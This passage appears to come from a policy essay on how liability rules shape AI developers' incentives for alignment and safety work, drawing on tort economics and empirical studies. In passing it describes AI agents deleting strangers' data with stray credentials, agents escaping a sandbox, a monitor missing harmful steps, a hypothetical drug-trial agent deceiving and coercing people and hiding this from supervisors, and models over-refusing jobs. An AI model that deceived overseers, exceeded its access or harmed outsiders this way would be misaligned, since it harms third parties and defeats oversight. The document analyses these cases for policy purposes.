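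But if courts could verify the deeper work and required it, negligence would give the developer a stronger reason to do it than strict liability would. Under negligence, stopping at routine checks would cost the developer $75,000 and doing the deeper work would cost $50,000, a difference of $25,000. Under strict liability the difference is only $5,000.

The negligence column also assumes that a careless developer pays for every accident, but under the usual rule on causation it might pay for none. Routine checks would have prevented only 40% of the accidents that happen when a developer does nothing, so no victim could show that the checks would probably have saved its data. A developer that foresaw this would skip the checks. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests extending the exception that some courts make for patients who lose a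 chance of a cure. Under this proposal, each victim would receive its loss multiplied by the chance that proper care would have prevented it, or $400,000 here. Doing nothing would then cost the developer $40,000 on average, more than the $15,000 price of the checks.

### Why sharing by fault need not weaken incentives

When a jury divides damages by fault, each company's share varies from case to case. If the deployer and the user were careful, a careless developer bears the whole loss.

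Suppose courts require the deeper work and the deployer has done everything it should. A developer that stops at routine checks expects to pay the full $60,000 in damages on top of the $15,000 it spent. If it did the deeper work, it would spend $50,000 and owe no damages. It would face the same choice if it were the only possible defendant.

Being able to split the bill does not make it worthwhile for both companies to be careless. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) explain why in *Joint Tortfeasors*, using the example of two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. Together, the careless firms pay for all the extra damage they cause, which is more than they save by being careless, so at least one of them would do better to take care. The other then faces the whole bill alone and has a reason to take care as well. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) is an early source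 on the economics of such cases.

The argument fails if part of the loss is assigned to someone who was not careless and does not pay. Kornhauser and Revesz show this for a rule that makes each firm pay only in proportion to the waste it dumped. The victim cannot recover the careful firm's portion, so the careless firm does not pay for part of the damage it caused. This problem should not arise under comparative fault unless jurors could assign a percentage of fault to the agent. If the agent got 60% of the fault under several liability, a developer that stopped at routine checks would expect to pay $39,000 in total, including the checks, so it would no longer have a reason to spend $50,000 on the deeper work.

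Strict liability is harder to share without diluting each company's incentive to prevent harm. Kornhauser and Revesz mention a remedy under which each company pays for all the extra damage its own conduct causes, but the payments would add up to more than the victim's loss. If the developer and the deployer could each have prevented the deletion, each might owe $1,000,000, and somebody would have to decide who receives the second $1,000,000.

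All of this requires courts to set the standard of care correctly. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, argues that negligence gives both sides efficient incentives only under unrealistically ideal conditions. Friedman would divide liability according to how much each party's actions raised the chance of an accident. This would avoid all-or-nothing blame, but a court would need good estimates of those chances, and some dilution would return because the shares must add up to 100%. *Sharing Residual Liability* defends sharing more narrowly, finding that it may be the best rule when, for example, the parties are similarly able to avoid the risk.

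### How liability reaches the developer through prices

A developer may have a reason to invest in safety even if only its customers are liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms bear all the losses from accidents, such as fines and damaged reputations. The provider still invests in safety, because firms will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents. But it has to bargain over its fees and keeps only part of what its work saves the firms, so it may invest too little.

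In the storage example, the deeper work would save a deployer $40,000 more than routine checks. If the developer could raise its fees by only half of that, the extra $20,000 would fall $15,000 short of the added cost of the deeper work, and the developer would stop at routine checks, as it does with a 50% strict share.

A developer with many customers has more reason to invest in alignment, because one round of training benefits all of them. In Tsoy's model, the developer's investment tends to grow with the number of customer firms. Those firms respond by cutting their own safety spending, sometimes to zero, but the overall level of safety does not fall. Making the developer itself liable changes little in the model.

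These results are less reassuring for third parties than for customers. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and counts only the accident costs that firms bear. If a third party cannot sue and nobody hears about its loss, that loss does not affect what a deployer will pay for a safer model.

### How much people use agents

People can reduce accidents by taking more care, using agents less, or keeping them away from risky jobs. Economists call the amount of use the activity level. A negligence rule does little to control it, because a developer that has taken the required care pays nothing for the remaining accidents, however widely it sells the model.

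Suppose the developer has run the routine checks and can sign up a second deployer for $40,000 of profit before any accidents. The deal adds a 6% chance of another $1,000,000 loss. Under negligence the developer goes ahead, although the deal costs society $20,000 more than it is worth. Under full strict liability the developer would already have done the deeper work, which improves the model for both deployers. The second deal would then add only $20,000 of expected loss, so it would be worth making.

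A developer can also reduce risk by waiting. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says he wants companies that are unsure about a system to hold it back until researchers have better tools for understanding it. Strict liability gives developers a reason to wait, while negligence usually does so only if a court would call the earlier release careless.

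If safety spending stopped working, using agents less would become more important. Arbel and colleagues think researchers may never solve the alignment problem, in which case holding humans liable could reduce accidents mainly by limiting where and how often people use agents.

Strict liability for developers affects users only through prices. A flat subscription costs a user the same for one risky job as for a thousand, so it doesn't discourage heavy use. But the provider in Tsoy's model invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed. Subscription pricing may therefore encourage both safer models and careless use.

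### Developers that cannot pay

A developer cannot lose more than it owns. If it owed $1,000,000 but had only $500,000 in assets, full strict liability would give it the same incentive as a 50% share, and it would stop at routine checks. It would choose the deeper work only if it had about $875,000 or more in assets.

This problem affects negligence less if the court can verify whether the developer took the right precaution. A developer with $600,000 would do the deeper work if the law required it, because doing so would remove its liability instead of only making an accident less likely.

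One company's insolvency can also change another's behaviour. If the deployer has no money, joint and several liability makes the developer pay for the whole loss. If paying would bankrupt the developer, it has little reason to limit the damage. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. Several liability sometimes provides better incentives because the developer owes only its own share, which it might be able to pay. Joint and several liability is the better rule when the developer can easily afford the whole loss.

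Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks which AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many startups probably could not. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, and both have grown so much since mid-2025 that those estimates are out of date. For losses like the one in the storage example, a small deployer is more likely than a leading developer to be unable to pay.

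### Catastrophes and near misses

Some harms would bankrupt almost any company. Writing in Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

When a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a catastrophe, Weil would charge the developer for that risk through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. In his example, an agent running a trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so the compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion,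 so each participant would receive a further $20 million.

A near miss like this one can be good evidence, because an agent that deceives its supervisors over a drug trial might also deceive them when more is at stake. But the award is probably too small. If only one in ten such releases led to a near miss that reached court, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of risk. For the expected payment to match the risk, the award would have to be $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover on Trout's estimate. Many developers could not pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

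Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that victims could rarely prove either. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The constitutional limit on the size of awards would be harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation.

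Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary widely, and that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee for each training run, based on expert surveys about the risk. Weil replies to the first point that every policy on catastrophic risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes it after seeing how the system failed. That is true, but a fee can be the same for every company that runs the same risk, and because developers know it in advance, they can plan around it much more easily than around a future jury's views.

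A company might also prevent the near misses without reducing the underlying danger. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees this could happen, so he would set the highest awards where precautions against the smaller harm would also make a catastrophe less likely. In the drug trial, training the agent not to deceive people might do both, whereas barring it from recruiting patients would do little to reduce the larger risk.

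### Alignment and cheaper substitutes

Damages depend on the harm an agent does, so even in ordinary cases a developer will buy whatever most cheaply reduces the damages it expects to pay, whether or not that improves the model.

**Narrower permissions.** Suppose the developer could spend $10,000 to supply its model with software that restricts what the agent can reach, lowering the risk from 10% to 3%. The total cost, including expected harm, would be $40,000, compared with $70,000 for deeper alignment work. Adding the deeper work would cost another $50,000 and save at most $30,000, so even a strictly liable developer would not do it.

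For this one accident, that is good for society too, because the data is safer at a lower cost. But the model still tends to use any credential it finds, and the restriction helps only where someone has installed it and it works. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of a sandbox that the company believed was closed. Better training could still protect outsiders after a restriction fails, if its effects carry over to situations the developer did not anticipate.

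A monitor that stops a harmful step protects the third party without changing the model. It also records what the agent tried to do, which can guide later training. But it can miss harmful steps, as Anthropic found when a newer monitor classified Mythos 5 as harmless.

**Disclaimers** cost almost nothing and can reduce what a company owes its customers, but they prevent harm only if someone acts on them. They do not bind third parties, whose claims therefore give a developer a reason to take precautions that prevent harm.

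Strict liability might make models refuse too many jobs, because a model that refuses a job cannot do harm with it. Suppose a job is worth $100 to the user, earns the developer $5 and carries an expected loss of $10 to strangers. Society gains if the agent does the job, but a strictly liable developer would lose $5 on average. The developer could charge $10 more for the job, which the user would gladly pay, but that is difficult under a flat subscription.

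Negligence can discourage testing, because a developer can lose by learning about a flaw. If a test shows that its model uses stray credentials, a court may decide that the developer should have done the deeper work, which costs $35,000 more than routine checks. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer with access to safety logs has to act on them, just as tugboat owners had to listen for storm warnings once they could buy radios. This rule is sensible once the logs exist, but it discourages developers from keeping them. Courts can reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself, although they then have to decide how much testing was enough.

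Full strict liability largely avoids this problem. The developer pays for the accident whether or not it knew of the flaw, so it gains from any test that helps it prevent accidents cheaply. Punitive damages for recklessness would bring the problem back, because recklessness depends on what the company knew. Haykel suggests that immunity from liability could encourage companies to be open about their practices, but it would have the same drawback for strangers as the RISE Act.

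Even under perfect liability rules, a developer would receive no payment for preventing accidents at other companies. Suppose a research project costs $90,000 and its published results would reduce expected losses by $40,000 at each of three competing developers. The project is worth $120,000 to society but only $40,000 to the company that pays for it, so none of the three would fund it alone. Trout considers such spillovers a serious problem for frontier AI companies, along with the race for market share. Weil would fund such research with prizes and other subsidies.

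### Respect for outsiders

Customers already reward some kinds of alignment. Users want an agent that follows instructions and leaves their own files intact, and they may switch to a competitor if it does not. Few users would pay extra for an agent that is considerate towards other companies. In the AXRP interview, Weil points out that a product's price does not reflect the harm it does to strangers. Trout similarly concludes from economic research on accidents that market pressure can partly substitute for liability when the victim is a customer, but that liability matters much more when the victim is a stranger.

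Obedience and respect for outsiders can also conflict. An agent trained only to please its user might break into another company's account to lower the user's bill, and the user might never learn how it saved the money. If the user ordered the break-in, a perfectly obedient agent would carry it out.

A developer liable only to its customers would have little financial reason to prevent its model from harming strangers for a user's benefit. If it also owes a duty to third parties, it may have to pay for that harm. It then gains from a model that treats other people's accounts as off limits, even when the user would prefer otherwise.

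This incentive applies only to losses that courts compensate. In a state where the economic-loss rule bars claims for lost data, the developer has more reason to train its model to be careful with a clinic's alarms than with a stranger's stored data. Training the model to respect all outsiders would protect both, but if that costs more, the law gives the developer a reason to choose the narrower training.

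### Who can prevent the accident most cheaply?

Economists often want to put liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Herbosch thinks this is generally the developer, which chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and whose model is too opaque for anyone else to repair. The developer can also spread the cost among its customers through its prices. Trout would go further for uninsurable risks and make developers exclusively liable.

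The argument is weaker when the deployer gave the agent its access. Suppose each deployer has a 10% chance of a $1,000,000 accident, and could cut that risk by 90% by spending $5,000 to confine the agent to its user's own storage. The developer's deeper work still costs $50,000 and cuts the risk by 80%. Together, the two precautions would lower it to 0.2%. The table shows the total cost to society, including accidents.

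| Who takes the precaution | One deployer | One hundred deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Developer only | $70,000 | $2,050,000 |
| Deployers only | $15,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Both | $57,000 | $750,000 |

A developer pays once for an alignment improvement that reaches every customer, so the improvement becomes more valuable as more deployers use the model. If there is only one deployer, that deployer is clearly the least-cost avoider, and the developer's alignment work is not worth its cost. If there are a hundred, society does best when the developer and all the deployers take precautions, so it is a mistake to look for a single least-cost avoider when a model is widely used.

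*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if several parties can each reduce a risk, any party the law does not hold liable has a reason to invest too little in reducing it. It adds that the law can now hold liable the person who approves an agent's last step, but not the designer of the memory system that caused the error.

If only the developer were liable, deployers would have little reason to restrict the agent's access (a moral hazard), and each would save $5,000 by leaving it wide open. If only the deployers were liable, each would restrict access. The developer's deeper alignment work would then save them a further $8,000 each, or $800,000 in total, and the developer could recover the $50,000 cost of that work through slightly higher fees. But deployers will pay those fees only if they can tell that the model is safer. Users are even less able to judge the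 model's training, though a user who knew about the danger could remove stray credentials.

A combined rule would work better on these figures. A deployer that failed to restrict access would bear the whole loss, and the developer would be strictly liable whenever the deployer had been careful. Each deployer would spend the $5,000 to avoid liability. With a hundred careful deployers, the developer would do the deeper work because it would reduce its expected costs from $1,000,000 to $250,000, including the $50,000 for the work itself. With one deployer, the developer would not do the work, which is also the cheapest result for society.

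The rule suits courts because they can tell from the agent's permissions whether the deployer restricted access, and they don't have to decide how much alignment training was reasonable. Its weakness is that the third party would go unpaid if a careless deployer had no money. A legislature could address that by making the developer pay first and recover the money from the deployer if it can. The developer would then have a reason to check how customers would use the model before selling them access.

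## What studies show about liability rules and safety

The calculations about developers' incentives used invented figures. Economists have measured how liability affected doctors, aircraft makers and medical suppliers, mostly by comparing places or products before and after the law changed. These studies do not cover AI developers, and they measure accidents, patents or new products, not alignment work.

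### Births after states limited joint liability

In the 1980s and 1990s many American states cut back joint and several liability. Under a typical reform, a victim could collect the whole award from one defendant only if that defendant was at least 50% responsible. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) estimated how each such reform affected deliveries, using a 10% sample of birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 in states that had changed their tort laws. The estimates allowed for differences between mothers, permanent differences between counties and each state's existing trend.

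| Outcome | After limits on joint liability | After caps on damages for pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | Down about 7% | Up about 5% |
| Preventable complications | Down 13% | Up 6% |
| Complications a doctor cannot prevent | No effect | No effect |
| Newborns' health scores | No effect | No effect |

The caps had the effect standard theory predicts, since doctors who expect to pay less take less care. The result for joint liability is more surprising, because legislators meant that reform to help defendants too. Currie and MacLeod argue that joint liability makes what a doctor risks depend less on the doctor's own conduct. A hospital may have to pay for the doctor's mistake, and a patient may sue the doctor over a nurse's mistake. Once the law limits joint liability, each of them is held responsible more often for their own carelessness.

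States often passed several reforms together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, but Currie and MacLeod also found the fall in complications when they analysed each reform alone. The doctors' reasons for fearing lawsuits are less clear, because their insurance premiums did not depend on their own records and claims seldom exceeded their cover. A lawsuit mainly took up their time, distressed them and hurt their reputations, so the study measures the effect of reputation as well as damages.

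### Accidental deaths

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, studied the same reform using American death certificates from 1981 to 2004. They excluded car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Deaths from the remaining accidents, such as falls, drownings and fires, fell by 2.8% after a state limited joint liability. If every state had done so, about 1,400 fewer people would have died each year.

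The effect was larger (about 4.6%) where the reform had been in force for more than five years. It was concentrated among small children and people over 65, which suggests that landlords and others responsible for buildings had become more careful. Deaths from car crashes and overdoses did not change, and other accidental deaths had not started to fall in the two years before a reform. Rubin and Shepherd had earlier found no significant effect, but they counted overdoses with the other accidents and did not allow each state its own trend. Carvell and colleagues have good reasons for changing both, but their result is only suggestive because the effect is small and depends on these choices.

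The storage example shows how the reform could increase care. Suppose a jury finds the developer and the deployer each 45% responsible and the user 10%. Under joint and several liability, the third party can collect the full $1,000,000 from the developer. If the developer then prefers not to sue the deployer, its own customer, for a contribution, the deployer pays nothing. Under the reformed rule, the developer and the deployer each owe $450,000, so the deployer has a reason to install the confirmation step. But the developer now risks less than half as much, and may take less care. Accidents become rarer only if the deployer's extra care outweighs any such reduction. A deployer with no money would have little reason to change anything.

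The theory in the same paper gives another reason why the results for doctors and landlords might not carry over to agents. Carvell and colleagues distinguish precautions that work together from precautions that can replace each other. An aircraft needs every mechanic to be careful, whereas a building site may be safe if either the contractor or the subcontractor checks it. When precautions can replace each other and courts cannot observe care perfectly, their model predicts too little care under the reformed rule. The deployer's confirmation step and the developer's training can largely replace each other, because either could have saved the data.

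### Suppliers that withdraw

Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the much richer company that had supplied one of the materials. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants, and large suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studied the consequences using US medical device patents that companies applied for between 1985 and 1995. It compared patents on implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents on other medical devices. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so it is less likely that the decline came from patients losing interest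 in implants. DuPont's own polymer patenting did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

Congress responded in 1998 by exempting material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract any benefit of having fewer faulty implants.

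They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because a few large suppliers serve many start-ups that would go bankrupt if they had to pay for a serious accident. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year from deployers that build agents for clinics, and expects to pay $30 million in damages because those deployers cannot. It might stop selling to them, even if the agents did patients far more good than harm. Requiring such deployers to carry insurance would be better.

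The comparison gives weaker support for exempting model developers altogether. A polymer supplier has little control over an implant's design, but a developer can change how its model behaves in every product built on it. The 1998 law also protected only suppliers that did not take part in the design. A developer whose training determines what an agent does with a credential it happens to find has helped design the agent, even if its contract says otherwise.

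### Research spending and new products

The implant case is unusual. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers and found that those with higher liability costs mostly did more research. For the average firm, liability costs raised research intensity by 15%. The effect turned negative only where those costs were very high. The positive effect was stronger for research on products than on production methods, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid claims about defective designs. But the data are a snapshot of the 1980s, and firms in inventive industries may face more lawsuits anyway. Some of the research may have been unrelated to safety.

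*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit over one type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were less likely to be linked to deaths and injuries than earlier ones.

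This is the most encouraging evidence for anyone who hopes liability will improve AI models, because it links lawsuits to safer designs and not just to more spending. It does not prove that damages led to the safer designs, since a mass lawsuit also brings bad publicity, and doctors may start to ask for safer devices.

### Two readings of the same evidence

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that liability to customers makes widely sold products much safer. They argue that buyers avoid dangerous products, that regulators already control many risks, and that legal costs equal or exceed what victims receive. Much of their evidence comes from industries where lawsuits suddenly multiplied:

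- Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell no faster than before.
- Makers of a common childhood vaccine faced an average of two lawsuits a year in 1978–1980 and 217 a year in 1985–1987, while the vaccine stayed essentially the same.
- John Graham, who studied American road deaths from 1950 to 1988, found no effect of liability large enough to detect.

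Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this evidence is too thin to justify abolishing a whole area of law. They point out that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, and that the studies measured what happened when liability became stricter, not how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. They also cite interviews with executives of large firms, which found that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, though often without making clear what design changes were needed.

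Both sides rely on Graham, who also examined five vehicle safety problems, including the exploding fuel tanks of the Ford Pinto. He concluded that none of the improvements had required liability, since reputation and regulators would eventually have produced them. But he thought liability had contributed to most of them and sometimes sped them up. Polinsky and Shavell emphasise the first finding, while Goldberg and Zipursky emphasise the second.

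Goldberg and Zipursky are right about what the studies compared, so the aircraft and vaccine figures are poor evidence against holding developers liable for carelessness. They are better evidence against expecting strict liability to improve safety much more than negligence does, which matters for the proposals in Congress.

Polinsky and Shavell themselves accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because the people whose coast it had polluted were mostly not the ones buying its petrol. The third party in the storage example also has no purchase to withhold, and no regulator inspects agents the way the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft.

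Liability can also affect how carefully people use a product. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. Manufacturers had built those planes decades earlier, so the change offers a rare way to isolate how owners and pilots respond, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* found that accidents became less likely after the change, which supports the worry that deployers would take less care if developers alone had to pay. However, a careless deployer loses little when its agent deletes a stranger's data, unlike a careless pilot, who may die in the crash. So ending the developer's liability would make deployers more careful only if they had to pay instead.

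### Insurers and AI agents

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability because the insurer pays the damages, but it can also strengthen that effect if the insurer charges careful companies less or refuses to cover careless ones.

In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described many insurers as preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to outsiders, and through policies for professional mistakes. Most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered.

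Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), thinks insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. She also says standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells risk evidence to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in both claims. The second fits poorly with the 2026 break-ins, where ordinary isolation of the test environment would have prevented much of the harm.

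Insurance policies that still cover AI may not be suited to agents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack and now have to reconsider that definition. In the storage example, the deployer's own agent broke into someone else's systems, so a policy written for victims of intruders might not cover the deployer.

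Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. If the deployer's policy excludes losses "arising out of" AI, the deployer could argue that this loss arose from an employee's careless choice of permissions. The insurer would answer that the AI system still deleted the data.

An insurance exclusion may make solvent companies more careful but leave the victims of small ones worse off. A deployer with $5 million in assets would have to pay the $1,000,000 itself, so it has more reason to prevent the deletion. A deployer with $200,000 would pay at most that amount, and the third party would lose the insurance money that might have covered the rest.

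Some new insurers want to control the risk as well as cover it. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that pays when its own monitor fails has good reason to improve it. But ten losses like the one in the storage example would use up the $10 million, unless larger insurers back Harbor.

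Abraham and Sharkey expect the availability of insurance to affect how much liability for AI it is reasonable to impose. A legislature might hesitate to make developers strictly liable for losses that nobody will insure. But if insurers are avoiding AI mainly because the law is unsettled, hesitating would be a mistake, because a clear rule would make the risk easier to price.

### Changes after the break-ins

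Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching its own records, and later asked its outside testers to commit to best practices. Fear of damages may have contributed to these steps, but so may other pressures. Reporters were covering the story, senators held a hearing, and business customers had reason to worry about their data. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, which could lead to action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

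Anthropic searched its records in July, two months before Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, so that lawsuit cannot have prompted the search. Anthropic could still have been preparing for lawsuits against it.

The company's admission that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence is better evidence that pressures other than damages mattered, since a company concerned only with damages would probably have kept quiet. Polinsky and Shavell make the same inference about Ford, which voluntarily modified older Pintos even though the repair could have looked like an admission of guilt. Neither case is conclusive, because a company may also hope that openness will persuade a jury not to punish it.

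The request to outside testers is also weak evidence of extra alignment work, because safer testing leaves the model itself unchanged.

### A study that could isolate liability

Researchers can study how liability rules affect doctors by comparing states that changed their law with states that did not, because a doctor practises in one state. This method would not work well for developers, who sell the same model in every state.

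Researchers could instead compare two kinds of harm. The new European product liability directive allows claims for a private person's lost photographs but not for a company's lost business records. Researchers could give agents released before and after the directive took effect an ordinary storage job, and leave a credential where they could find it. The credential would open private photographs in half the runs and business records in the other half. Press coverage and customers' complaints should push companies to protect both kinds of data, so any extra improvement for photographs would be evidence that liability had an effect.

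They should also run each test twice, once with the deployer's restrictions on and once with them off. The runs without restrictions would show whether the model itself had improved. The table gives made-up figures for the share of runs in which the agent deletes the data.

| Data at risk | Restrictions | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private photographs | Off | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
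| Business records | Off | 10% | 7% | 3 points |
| Private photographs | On | 6% | 1% | 5 points |
| Business records | On | 6% | 4% | 2 points |

On these figures, liability would account for two percentage points of the improvement in the model and three points of the improvement in the product as sold.

Comparing how agents treat photographs and business records could miss a real effect of liability. Training a model to leave photographs alone would probably make it more careful with business records too, which would shrink the difference between the two. Companies have also known about the directive since 2024 and may have prepared early, so the researchers would need to include agents from before then. The comparison could also show an effect that liability didn't cause, if privacy regulators became stricter about photographs at the same time.

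There are also few leading developers, so one company's change of policy could determine the study's result. There are many more deployers, so the study's findings would be more reliable for restrictions than for alignment. To learn more about alignment, researchers would need developers' records of what they spent on it and when they decided to spend it.
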